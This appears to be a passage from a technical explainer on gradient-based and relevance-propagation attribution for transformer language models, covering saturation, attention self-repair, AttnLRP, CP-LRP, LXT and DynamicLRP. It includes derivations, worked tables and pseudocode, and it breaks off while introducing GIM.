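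The assumption that all other tokens have equal scores is also a simplification. Many models place a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, which act as an "attention sink" when nothing else in the context is a strong match. *FocuSFT* (2026) examined a 4,096-token sample after standard fine-tuning and found that only 13.5% of the attention went to the context's content, while the sink took most of the rest. One sample at one length can't establish a trend, but it does show that the relevant token competes with the sink as well as with the distractors.

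Dilution reduces a token's actual effect on the logit, so the resulting low score for a head is correct. For example, if full weight on the relevant token adds 10 to the logit and the other tokens add nothing, removing that token lowers the logit by 7.5 at 1,000 tokens but only by 0.3 at 100,000. But dilution cannot fully explain the password test results. The models still answered correctly at 10,000 tokens, so at least some heads must have kept enough weight on the message.

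### The softmax derivative and saturation

A head that stays sharp has the opposite problem. Let $g_k = \partial z / \partial s_k$ be the rate at which the logit rises as position $k$ gets more weight. It equals the dot product of $\partial z / \partial o$ with $V_k$. Raising the score $a_j$ increases position $j$'s own weight at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers the weight of each other position $k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. The chain rule then gives

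$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big) = s_j \sum_k s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

The second step uses the fact that the weights sum to one. The sum $\sum_k s_k g_k$ is the weighted average of $g$ over the positions the head attends to. A position therefore gets a large gradient only if it has substantial weight and its value helps the output much more than that average.

When one position has most of the weight, it largely determines the average, so the difference nearly disappears. If that position has a weight of 0.98 and $g = 10$, and $g = 0$ at all other positions, the gradient is $0.98 \times 0.02 \times 10$, or about 0.2. Yet removing the position would lower the logit by 9.8. This effect is called saturation, and it also occurred in the capped fund.

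The gradient underestimates the effect of a moderate change. Lowering the dominant score by 3.9 would reduce its weight to 0.5 and lower the logit by 4.8, but the drop estimated from the gradient is only about 0.8.

The formula also implies that the gradients over all attention scores in a row sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. If one relevant token has a positive gradient and all the distractors have negative ones, the negative gradients add up to the same magnitude as the positive one. Half of the total absolute gradient on the scores then falls on distractors, whatever the prompt length.

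For a fixed lead, saturation decreases as the context gets longer, because the added distractors reduce the dominant token's weight. The values below again use a lead of 8, with $g = 10$ for the relevant token and $g = 0$ for the rest.

| Context length | Attention weight | Gradient on its attention score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 1.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

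The gradient is largest when the weight is 0.5, which requires a lead of $\ln(n-1)$, or 9.2 at 10,000 tokens. It falls below half its maximum if the lead differs from this by more than about 1.8. Since spreads vary so much between heads, many heads in a long prompt probably lie outside this range. In some, the relevant token would have too little weight to get much gradient, and in others it would have so much weight that the gradient vanishes. This is an inference, because neither the formula nor the measured spreads give the distribution of leads for relevant tokens.

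*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same vanishing derivative and points out that gradient can still flow through the values inside an attention layer. When the dominant token has an attention weight of 0.98, the gradient on its value vector is close to the maximum. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities has no second route for the gradient, so the paper explains the logit instead of the probability. The password test differentiated the probability, so saturation could also have weakened its gradient at that softmax.

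### Attention self-repair

The same cancellation can occur when two or more positions share the weight. Suppose the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and $g$ is 10, 10 and 0. The first two positions carry the answer equally well and have the same $g$, so the difference between them adds nothing to the gradient. Only their difference from the third position contributes, and the attention scores of the first two positions each get a gradient of $0.49 \times 0.02 \times 10 = 0.098$.

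*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. Suppressing one of the two scores makes the softmax shift weight to the other position, which supplies the same information. In the paper's simplest example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two scores leaves the output at 1, but suppressing both reduces it to 0.

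They prove a general version. If the positions whose weight exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$ hold almost all the weight, and $g$ is nearly the same for each of them, then the gradient on each of their attention scores is close to zero. The proof uses the difference form of the derivative. Terms that compare two of these positions vanish because $g_j - g_k$ is close to zero, and the remaining terms vanish because the other positions have almost no weight. Saturation is the special case where only one position exceeds the threshold.

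Leave-one-out detects a single dominant token but, like the gradient, misses two tokens that carry the same information.

Edin and colleagues argue that a low score is wrong here, though this isn't obvious, since neither token was necessary. They use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad: if two soldiers fire at once and either shot would kill, both are responsible, although removing one shot would change nothing. They exclude components that start to contribute only after something else is removed. Archduke Franz Ferdinand might have died of cancer if he hadn't been assassinated, but that doesn't make cancer a cause of his death. Crediting both copies of a fact seems right for someone looking for the evidence behind an answer, because a method that scores both near zero would miss the fact.

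Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in instruction-tuned Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models. They ranked all attention weights by $g_j s_j$ and kept the rows (one row per query and head) that contained a weight in the top 1%. From these, they selected rows in which at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of $g$ across those positions was below 10% of its mean. Between 65 and 1,200 rows per input met these conditions.

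LLaMA-3.2 1B has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so a prompt of 336 tokens contains about 172,000 attention rows. Even 1,200 rows would be less than 1% of that total. The selected rows matter more than this share suggests, because the selection starts from the most influential weights. However, their count does not show how much of the total signal is lost in the model's gradient.

Edin and colleagues also compared suppressing the two largest scores in a row together with suppressing each one separately. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as expected under self-repair. This held with both a stricter and a looser limit on the variation in $g$, although the looser limit added rows with weaker self-repair. They measured the effect as the change in $\sum_k g_k s_k$ within the row and did not rerun the rest of the model, so later components could not compensate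 and confuse the result. The comparison therefore confirms the mechanism inside a head but does not show how much it changes the final answer.

### Whether repetition makes self-repair more common

Self-repair requires redundancy, and long prompts often contain a lot of it. A contract may repeat the same definition in several clauses, and a set of retrieved news articles may report the same event. More repetition should produce more rows in which several heavily weighted positions carry the same information, but this is an inference. Edin and colleagues used inputs that averaged between 78 and 1,184 tokens, depending on the dataset, and do not break their counts down by length.

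Dilution counteracts it. The next table adds a second copy of the relevant token to the earlier example, so both copies lead the distractors by 8 and have $g = 10$. The last two columns show how much the logit falls after removal if $g$ stays fixed.

| Context length | Weight of each copy | Gradient on each score | Loss without one copy | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 9.84 |
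| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 8.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.44 | 3.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

With a fixed number of copies, self-repair weakens as the context gets longer. At 100 tokens, removing one copy has almost no effect because its attention weight shifts to the other copy. At 100,000 tokens, the distractors have 94% of the weight, and nearly all of the removed copy's weight shifts to them instead. The losses from removing each copy alone then add up to almost the loss from removing both, so self-repair has practically disappeared.

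If the number of copies instead grows with the text, at one per 1,000 tokens, the copies together keep 75% of the weight at any length. At 10,000 tokens there are ten copies, and removing all of them lowers the logit by 7.5, while removing any one lowers it by only 0.2. The gradient on each score is 0.19, compared with 1.88 for the single copy at 1,000 tokens. Some of this drop is justified, since ten equally important copies should each get a tenth of the credit. But in a ranked list of tokens, a fact that appears ten times could fall below a less important one that appears once.

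Sharp heads and repeated facts therefore make self-repair more likely, while plain filler text reduces it. One could test this directly by planting the same fact once, twice and ten times in prompts of several lengths, then comparing the effect of removing all copies together with that of removing a single copy in each case.

### Rescaling in normalization layers

Normalization can also hide the effect of removing a component from the residual stream, because the normalization layer's divisor shrinks and the layer scales up whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (cited by Edin and colleagues) showed that this rescaling can compensate for removed layers.

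A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose two tokens each contribute 4.5 to the stream in the direction that favors the answer, and everything else contributes 1 at a right angle to it. The stream has length $\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2} = 9.06$, so after division by the length, the answer direction has the value 0.994. Removing one of the tokens halves the signal but lowers the value by less than 2%, to $4.5/\sqrt{4.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.976$. If the divisor had stayed at 9.06, the value would have fallen to 0.497. The gradient accounts for the change in the divisor, so its first-order estimate of the drop is only 0.006, compared with an actual drop of 0.018.

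Gradient × input loses more signal at normalization layers than the gradient norm does. Scaling a normalization layer's input up or down barely changes its output, so the derivative along the input vector is almost zero. It would be exactly zero without the tiny constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero. Achtibat and colleagues describe the same problem using a linear approximation of the layer. With typical settings, the approximation assigns more than 99% of the output to a constant term rather than to any of the inputs.

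This is a particular problem at the embeddings. Llama 2 and similar models normalize each token's embedding before the first attention block uses it, so halving the embedding doesn't change the token's query, key or value in that block. Gradient × input estimates what would happen if the embedding shrank toward zero, so it misses the token's entire effect through the first attention block. It captures only the embedding's direct contribution to the residual stream, which shrinks relative to what the layers add.

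This mechanism does not depend directly on prompt length, since normalization works on each position separately. Length could matter indirectly by changing the vectors that reach the layer, but that is only a plausible argument.

### Double counting in products

Gradients can also overstate importance. If an output is the product of two quantities, the gradient with respect to each is the other, so gradient × input assigns the whole product to each. Edin and colleagues give an example in which the true change is 180 and the gradient estimate is 360. A product such as 12 × 15 gives these figures when both factors drop to zero, because the product falls by 180 but each factor gets a score of 180, which adds up to 360.

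Achtibat and colleagues prove the same result for matrix products. A propagation rule that treats each matrix in turn as constant passes back twice the total it received. They also show that Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added, give each of two factors half the product.

Each score of 180 correctly measures the effect of removing one factor, but adding the scores together introduces an error. Separate scores add up to less than the joint effect in self-repair, where either part is enough, and to more in a product, where both parts are necessary.

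Products of this kind occur in three places in the models that Edin and colleagues tested: between queries and keys, between attention weights and values, and in the MLP, where one set of activations gates another. Double counting inflates some scores more than others because information can also bypass a block through the residual stream, so some paths through the network contain fewer products. A token whose influence passes through many products can therefore outrank one that contributes just as much by a more direct path.

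The number of quantities multiplied together determines the size of this error. For a single matrix product, the proof gives a factor of two whether the context has 100 tokens or 100,000, so a longer context does not by itself increase double counting.

### Noise in deep networks

The last cause is noise. In deep networks, the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs, so its value at one input may be a poor guide to how the network behaves on similar inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues named this gradient shattering in 2017. Achtibat and colleagues blame it for the noisy attributions that gradient × input produces in deep models.

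Two common remedies, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, average many gradients. SmoothGrad computes them on copies of the input with random noise added. Achtibat and colleagues tested both with 20 gradients per explanation. The first two columns below give a faithfulness score, which compares the model's output when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first with its output when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first. The last two give the share of questions from the SQuAD v2 reading test for which the top-scoring token was part of the correct answer. Higher is better in every column.

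| Method | LLaMA 2-7B, movie reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

Integrated gradients clearly improved on gradient × input for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, but on Flan-T5 it did little better than random scores. SmoothGrad helped slightly in one column and hurt in the other three. Edin and colleagues also found integrated gradients erratic. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, switching from gradient × input to integrated gradients raised comprehensiveness from 0.09 to 0.51 for Gemma-2 2B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.00 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

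Averaging gradients is unreliable, probably because it can remove random errors but not the systematic ones caused by saturation and self-repair. If a prompt contains two copies of a fact, a little noise leaves both copies in place, so SmoothGrad averages many gradients that are all close to zero. Integrated gradients moves further from the input and can escape saturation, as it did in the capped fund example. But with a zero baseline, normalization restores the shrunken embeddings to full size before the first attention block, so that block's input stays the same along almost the entire path. Both methods also evaluate the model at embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary.

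It is unclear how much shattering affects language models, if at all. Achtibat and colleagues observed that attributions in large language models are sparse and "lack visible noise", unlike those in vision transformers. They suggest that text may be more robust than images because it consists of discrete tokens. On a vision transformer, a rule that damps noise raised the faithfulness score of an earlier form of LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. But they were discussing LRP rules, and elsewhere in the paper they attribute the low faithfulness of gradient-based methods to noise, so their observation doesn't show that plain gradients are free of noise in language models.

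Gradient shattering comes from network depth, and a longer prompt adds no layers, so the noise on each token does not necessarily increase. No measurement here compares per-token noise at different prompt lengths, so any link between shattering and context length is supported only by argument.

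## How AttnLRP passes relevance through attention

AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the value of the logit among the tokens instead of measuring the logit's slope. Like plain gradient saliency, it needs a single backward pass, but it changes how the signal crosses activation functions, products and normalization layers. It keeps the ordinary derivative of the softmax, so saturation and self-repair still weaken the signal that travels back through the attention weights.

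### Conservation and the ε-rule

LRP treats every entry of every vector in the network as a neuron and gives it a relevance, which is its share of the output value. The pass starts at the chosen logit, whose relevance equals its own value, and moves back one layer at a time. With $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ for the amount that neuron $j$ passes to its input $i$,

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad \sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j .$$

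The equation on the right expresses conservation, which means each neuron passes on as much relevance as it receives. Relevance therefore sums to the logit in every layer. If the logit is 12 and a token ends up with a relevance of 3, that token accounts for a quarter of the logit. A gradient norm can't be read as a share of the logit in this way.

Many ways of dividing relevance satisfy conservation, including equal shares for all inputs. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the standard choice is the ε-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

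$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number with the same sign as $z_j$, which prevents division by zero. In the fund without a cap, the rule gives the two investments 105,000 and 10,000, the same as gradient × input. The rule also applies to the residual stream, where it splits relevance between a block's output and the existing vector in proportion to what each adds.

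The bias $b_j$ also receives a share of the relevance. LRP usually treats it as an extra neuron, so the total still matches the logit, but the bias's share never reaches a token. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest testing LRP code by setting all biases to zero, because the token scores should then add up to the logit.

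Conservation fixes only the signed sum of the relevance scores, so it does not stop attribution from spreading over irrelevant text. If two inputs contribute 101 and −100 to an output of 1, the ε-rule splits a relevance of 1 into 101 and −100. Thousands of distractors could likewise have large scores that cancel, and the sum would still be correct.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

For operations that are not linear, AttnLRP derives its rules from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017. The idea is to replace each operation with a linear approximation around some reference point and then divide relevance as in a linear layer. The approximation has the form

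$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j ,$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the derivative of output $j$ with respect to input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde b_j$ collects everything the linear terms miss. Input $i$ receives the fraction $J_{ji}x_i / f_j(x)$ of $R_j$. For a linear layer this is the ε-rule, and if the reference point is the actual input, it is gradient × input for that one operation. The framework leaves two choices open: the reference point, and whether to keep $\tilde b_j$ as a bias term, spread it over the inputs or drop it. The versions of LRP for transformers differ mainly in these choices.

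### Earlier forms of LRP for transformers

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding and colleagues first applied it to attention in a 2017 study of machine translation. Two groups published variants for transformers in 2021. Voita, Sennrich and Titov approximated the softmax linearly and spread the bias term evenly over the attention scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf passed each attention weight's relevance directly to its score and rescaled relevance at matrix products to restore its total.

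Both ways of handling the softmax keep the total relevance constant, but they can assign relevance to an attention score that equals zero. The next step back then divides by that zero, or by the tiny $\varepsilon$ that replaces it, and the result explodes. Achtibat and colleagues tested each one in LLaMA 2-7B on a passage about Mount Everest, with AttnLRP's rules everywhere else. Relevance values reached about $10^{15}$ in size, compared with at most 4 under AttnLRP, and the heat maps looked like random noise.

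Ali and colleagues avoided the problem in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) by holding the attention weights constant. With fixed weights, a head's output is a linear function of the values, so the ε-rule applies and conserves relevance. They also held the divisor in normalization layers constant. This method is called CP-LRP, short for conservative propagation LRP. Their code did not propagate relevance through the MLPs, and Arras and colleagues credit Eberle and colleagues (2023) with the first implementation for a complete transformer.

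CP-LRP is stable because it passes no relevance through the keys. In the password prompt, "password" and "Hagazin" would receive no relevance for helping to set the attention weights, although they could still receive some if other heads had moved their content into the values.

### Activation functions and products

AttnLRP keeps the ε-rule for linear layers and adds rules for the other operations. An activation function has one input and one output, so the input receives all the relevance:

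$$R_{\text{in}} = R_{\text{out}} .$$

This identity rule removes saturation at activation functions. In the capped fund, where both gradients were zero, it passes the full payout of 100,000 back to the total $C$. The ε-rule then divides this into 91,304 and 8,696, the same scores as integrated gradients. (Writing the cap as a constant minus a ReLU would instead send everything to the constant, so the result depends on how the formula is written.)

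Llama models use the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. At an input of −1.28, SiLU's slope is zero, so the plain gradient passes nothing back even though the neuron outputs −0.28. The identity rule still passes the output's relevance back to the input.

AttnLRP still gives a token no relevance for keeping a neuron switched off. A ReLU neuron at zero contributes nothing to the next layer, so it receives no relevance and has none to pass back to the token that suppressed it.

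For a product of $N$ factors, AttnLRP gives each factor an equal share:

$$R_{\text{factor}} = \frac{1}{N}\,R_{\text{product}} .$$

Shapley values give this same split, and Achtibat and colleagues also derive it from a Taylor expansion. In the earlier example of 12 × 15, each factor gets 90 instead of 180, so the product is no longer counted twice.

A matrix product combines products with a sum, so the rule has two steps. For one query, entry $p$ of the head's output is $o_p = \sum_j s_j V_{jp}$. The ε-rule first divides the relevance $R_p$ among the terms of this sum, and each term then gives half to its weight and half to its value:

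$$R(s_j) = \sum_p \frac{s_j V_{jp}}{2\,o_p + \varepsilon}\,R_p , \qquad R(V_{jp}) = \frac{s_j V_{jp}}{2\,o_p + \varepsilon}\,R_p .$$

For a given query, each token's attention weight receives as much relevance as its value vector, summed over the vector's entries. AttnLRP also splits relevance equally between queries and keys. Llama's gated MLPs need the equal split too, because they multiply two sets of activations.

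Equal shares preserve the total, but neither share equals the effect of removing that factor.

### The softmax

The attention weights now have relevance that must reach the attention scores. For scores $a_i$ and weights $s_i$, AttnLRP uses

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big) .$$

This rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input, with the remainder kept as a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by noting that a softmax over $n$ scores of zero still outputs $1/n$ for each. Some of the output is therefore present without any input, and earlier variants were unstable because they attributed all of it to the scores. A score of zero gets no relevance under this rule, so there is no division by zero afterward.

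Arras and colleagues prove that the softmax rule is exactly gradient × input. It therefore doesn't fix saturation or self-repair. In both cases the bracketed term is close to zero, so almost no relevance reaches the attention scores.

AttnLRP still passes relevance to the tokens in these cases, because half of the head's relevance goes through the values. Both copies of a repeated fact can therefore score well if the head reads the fact from their values. But plain gradient × input also passes relevance through the values, so this isn't an advantage of AttnLRP's softmax rule.

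The bias term also breaks conservation, and not always by absorbing relevance. Return to the relevant token whose score leads all the others by 8. Suppose its score is 8, the distractors have scores of zero, and only the relevant token's value contributes to the output. The softmax then passes back the following multiples of the relevance it received:

| Context length | Attention weight | Relevance passed to scores ÷ relevance received |
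|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 7.8 |

At 100 tokens, the bias absorbs three quarters of the relevance. At 10,000 tokens, its relevance is negative and more than five times as large as the amount received, which balances the excess passed to the attention scores. Achtibat and colleagues describe the bias as absorbing a portion of the relevance, but this is true only of fairly concentrated heads. In a long prompt, AttnLRP's token scores can add up to much more or much less than the logit, so a token's score should not be read as a percentage of the logit.

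### Normalization layers

AttnLRP also applies the identity rule to the division $x_i / r$ in normalization layers, where $r$ is the standard deviation or root mean square. This is equivalent to treating $r$ as a constant. Ali and colleagues had proposed this as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion around zero. The layer's other steps, subtracting the mean and applying the learned rescaling, are linear and follow the ε-rule.

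This probably makes the biggest difference from gradient × input, which loses nearly all its signal at these layers. In the earlier example, two tokens each contributed 4.5 toward the answer, but each token's gradient × input was only 0.006. With a constant divisor of 9.06, each token gets 4.5/9.06 = 0.497, and the two add up to the full normalized value of 0.994.

The rule also restores the effect of a token's embedding on the first attention block, which gradient × input missed.

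The rule divides credit between two tokens that are jointly responsible, so a token can have a share of 0.497 even though removing it would lower the value by only 0.018. The rule also leaves out how a component changes the divisor. If a token adds a large vector that is irrelevant to the answer, the divisor grows and every other contribution shrinks, but the token gets no negative relevance for this.

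None of these rules reduces gradient noise, since the ε-rule uses the same derivatives as the plain gradient. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε-rule in most linear layers with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. The strength of this weighting needs tuning for each model, and they found the γ-rule unnecessary for text.

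### One attention head by hand

Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the tokens' one-dimensional values are 5 and 0. The head's output is $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 4$, and we assume its relevance is also 4.

Only the first token contributes to the sum, so its term receives all 4 units of relevance. The equal split gives 2 to the token's value and 2 to its attention weight. The second token's value and attention weight receive none.

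Attention scores of $\ln 4 = 1.386$ and 0 produce these weights. The softmax rule gives

$$R(a_1) = 1.386\,(2 - 0.8 \times 2) = 0.55, \qquad R(a_2) = 0\,(0 - 0.2 \times 2) = 0,$$

and the bias term absorbs the remaining 1.45. Each score is the product of a query and a key, so the 0.55 splits once more, into 0.28 for the query and 0.28 for the first token's key. The table compares this with the other methods.

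| Method | Value of token 1 | Key of token 1 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient × input | 4.00 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 6.22 |
| CP-LRP | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| AttnLRP | 2.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.55 |

Compared with the plain gradient, AttnLRP halves the gradient that reaches the values and quarters the gradient that reaches the queries and keys. This is true of any head, because AttnLRP halves the gradient at each product, and the value route contains one product while the key route contains two. Inside attention, AttnLRP therefore only rescales each route, so a token that gets almost nothing from the plain gradient on the key route also gets almost nothing from AttnLRP there.

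Now add 1 to both attention scores, making them 2.386 and 1. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the weights and the output stay the same. The relevance does not:

$$R(a_1) = 2.386 \times 0.4 = 0.95, \qquad R(a_2) = 1 \times (-0.4) = -0.40 .$$

The second token's score now has negative relevance, although the head's behavior hasn't changed. The sum is still 0.55, so adding 1 has moved 0.40 of relevance from the second score to the first. Subtracting 1.386 from both original scores gives a worse result, because the first score becomes zero and gets no relevance, while the second gets all 0.55 even though the second token's value is zero.

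How AttnLRP divides relevance among attention scores therefore depends on a quantity that has no effect on the model. This happens because AttnLRP multiplies by $a_i$, which measures each score relative to zero, while a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Plain gradient × input has the same problem. CP-LRP avoids it by assigning no relevance to the scores.

Whether the shift changes the final token scores depends on where it comes from. If a layer adds the same bias vector to every key and this raises all the scores by 1, the ε-rule assigns the extra relevance to the bias, and the tokens' scores do not change. If the shift comes from something that all the tokens' own vectors share, the tokens receive the extra relevance, so the first token's key gets 0.48 and the second's gets −0.20. With thousands of distractors, each one could get a small negative score this way, but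 the size of the effect in real models can't be derived from the rules and would have to be measured.

### The same scores from a modified gradient

The original implementation of AttnLRP calculated relevance explicitly at every layer. Arras and colleagues prove that an ordinary gradient computation gives the same scores if the program changes a few local derivatives and multiplies the result by the embeddings.

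The proof works back through one operation at a time. Suppose that at the output of a linear layer, each neuron's relevance is its gradient times its value, $R_j = g_j z_j$. The chain rule gives input $i$ the gradient $\sum_j W_{ji}\,g_j$. Multiplying by the input's value and substituting $g_j = R_j/z_j$ gives

$$x_i \sum_j W_{ji}\, g_j = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j}\,R_j ,$$

which is the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. Relevance at the input is therefore also gradient times value, and the argument repeats for the layer before. It starts at the logit, where the gradient is 1 and the relevance equals the logit. Each of the other rules only needs a local derivative that makes the same relation hold:

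| Operation | Ordinary derivative | Derivative for AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | the weight, or 1 | unchanged |
| Activation function $g(x)$ | $g'(x)$ | $g(x)/x$ |
| Product $ab$, with respect to $a$ | $b$ | $b/2$ |
| Softmax | $s_i(1-s_i)$ and $-s_i s_j$ | unchanged |
| Normalization $x/r$ | includes the change in $r$ | treats $r$ as constant |

This version does not divide by $z_j$, so linear layers need no $\varepsilon$ for stability. It also shows that AttnLRP is gradient × input saliency with three kinds of local derivative replaced.

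Automatic differentiation libraries have an operation, `detach` in PyTorch, that makes the backward pass treat a quantity as constant. That is enough to implement all the changes without altering the model's output. The following pseudocode covers a Llama-style model:

```python
def half(y):                  # products: halve the gradient
    return 0.5 * y + (0.5 * y).detach()

def activation(x):            # slope becomes silu(x) / x
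    return x * (silu(x) / x).detach()

def normalize(x, scale):      # divisor held constant
    return scale * x / rms(x).detach()

def attention(q, k, v, mask):
    scores = half(q @ k.T) / sqrt(d)
    weights = softmax(scores + mask)    # ordinary derivative
    return half(weights @ v)

def mlp(x):
    return W_down(half(activation(W_gate(x)) * W_up(x)))

e = embed(tokens)             # track gradients for e
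logit = model(e)[last_position, chosen_token]
logit.backward()
relevance = (e * e.grad).sum(over embedding entries)
```

Real code must also handle an activation input of exactly zero, for which it can return a constant zero.

Multiplying activations by gradients at an intermediate layer gives the relevance of the neurons there. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. Given the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the model answered "Arctic", and one of the most relevant neurons was active mainly on text about cold temperatures. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that relevance can help find neurons that are useful to edit. But because they changed both neurons together, we can't tell how much the first one mattered by itself.

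### Time and memory

Like the plain gradient, AttnLRP needs one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues timed the modified gradient against the older explicit code on sentences from a grammar test. The modified gradient was 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast on BERT-base, a small text encoder, and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2 1B.

Memory is the tighter limit because a backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer. Methods that rerun the model on altered inputs can discard these results as they go. Gradient checkpointing needs less memory because it stores the results of only some layers and recomputes the rest, which adds a second forward pass. The memory needed then grows with the square root of the number of layers. For a model with 64 layers, the program could store eight checkpoints and recompute eight layers at a time.

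Even with checkpointing, Achtibat and colleagues could not run LRP on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 with its full context of 4,096 tokens on four 40-gigabyte graphics cards, although perturbation methods did fit on the same machine. They also could not use FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention that avoids storing the full matrix of attention weights, because their code needed access to those weights.

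That matrix uses a lot of memory for long prompts because it grows with the square of the length. For 32 heads and 10,000 tokens, at two bytes per entry, it takes up 6.4 gigabytes in every layer. The modified gradient offers a way around this because it leaves the softmax derivative unchanged. A program could run FlashAttention as usual, then halve the gradient for the values and quarter it for the queries and keys. The scores should agree up to rounding error.

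### What the LXT library supports

LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers", is the AttnLRP team's own software. It includes both the explicit version and the modified gradient, which it recommends for most users. It works by replacing parts of a model's code before the model loads, so each model family needs its own configuration. The package page for version 2.1, LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*, lists this support:

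| Model family | Status |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 and 3 | supported |
| Gemma 3 | supported |
| Qwen 2 | supported |
| Qwen 3 | experimental, with scores skewed toward the first token |
| BERT | supported |
| GPT-2 | supported, works best with contrastive explanations |
| Vision transformers | supported |

The warning about Qwen 3 matters when ranking tokens, because code that runs without errors can still give distorted scores. *Debug XAI*, a separate toolkit for investigating model failures, bundles a copy of LXT that also has a configuration for OLMo 3.

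GPT-2 needs special treatment because its logits are mostly negative. Relevance starts from the value of the logit, so a negative logit can flip the signs of the token scores, especially in short prompts. The problem is similar to the one with attention scores, because adding a constant to every logit changes the value that LRP divides up but not the predicted probabilities. LXT's *Quickstart* suggests a contrastive explanation, which starts the backward pass with 1 at the chosen token and −1/N at all the others, where N is the vocabulary size. A constant added to every logit then almost cancels out. *Quickstart* notes that no official benchmark supports this remedy yet and offers CP-LRP as an alternative for GPT-2.

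LXT also works with models whose weights have been compressed to 4 bits, provided the relevance uses at least 16-bit numbers. According to LXT, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

### DynamicLRP and rules for single operations

Separate configurations for each model family are hard to maintain as architectures change. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic tensor operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Automatic differentiation already records every model as a graph of these operations, so DynamicLRP can follow that graph backward without changes to the model's code.

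The graph lacks some of the information that explicit LRP needs. The derivative of $a + b$ is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch does not store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues back through the graph until it reaches an operation that stored a usable value. It then recomputes the missing inputs from that value and completes the postponed step. Even with this extra work, the running time scales the same way as an ordinary backward pass. The modified gradient avoids this problem because the correct gradient for addition is 1.

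Lee and Millan Arias's example rule for addition also differs from the ε-rule, because it splits relevance in proportion to each term's absolute value. If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $a + b$ has a relevance of 2, the ε-rule assigns 3 and −1, while their rule assigns 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2. Using absolute values prevents large scores from canceling, but it gives positive relevance to a term that lowered the output. Scores from DynamicLRP and LXT may therefore differ even when both use AttnLRP's rules for attention.

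DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including the speech model Whisper and Mamba, an architecture without attention. This coverage does not measure the quality of the resulting scores. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for the existing AttnLRP code, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory instead of 0.96. That comparison skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does. The tests on text excluded examples longer than 512 tokens.

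## How GIM changes the backward pass

AttnLRP keeps the ordinary softmax derivative, so attention self-repair still hides important attention scores from it. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) changes that derivative. Edin and colleagues introduced the method in May 2025 and have since revised and retitled their paper. GIM leaves the forward pass alone, so the model's output stays the same, and makes three changes to backpropagation:

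- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature before differentiating the softmax.
- It treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant.
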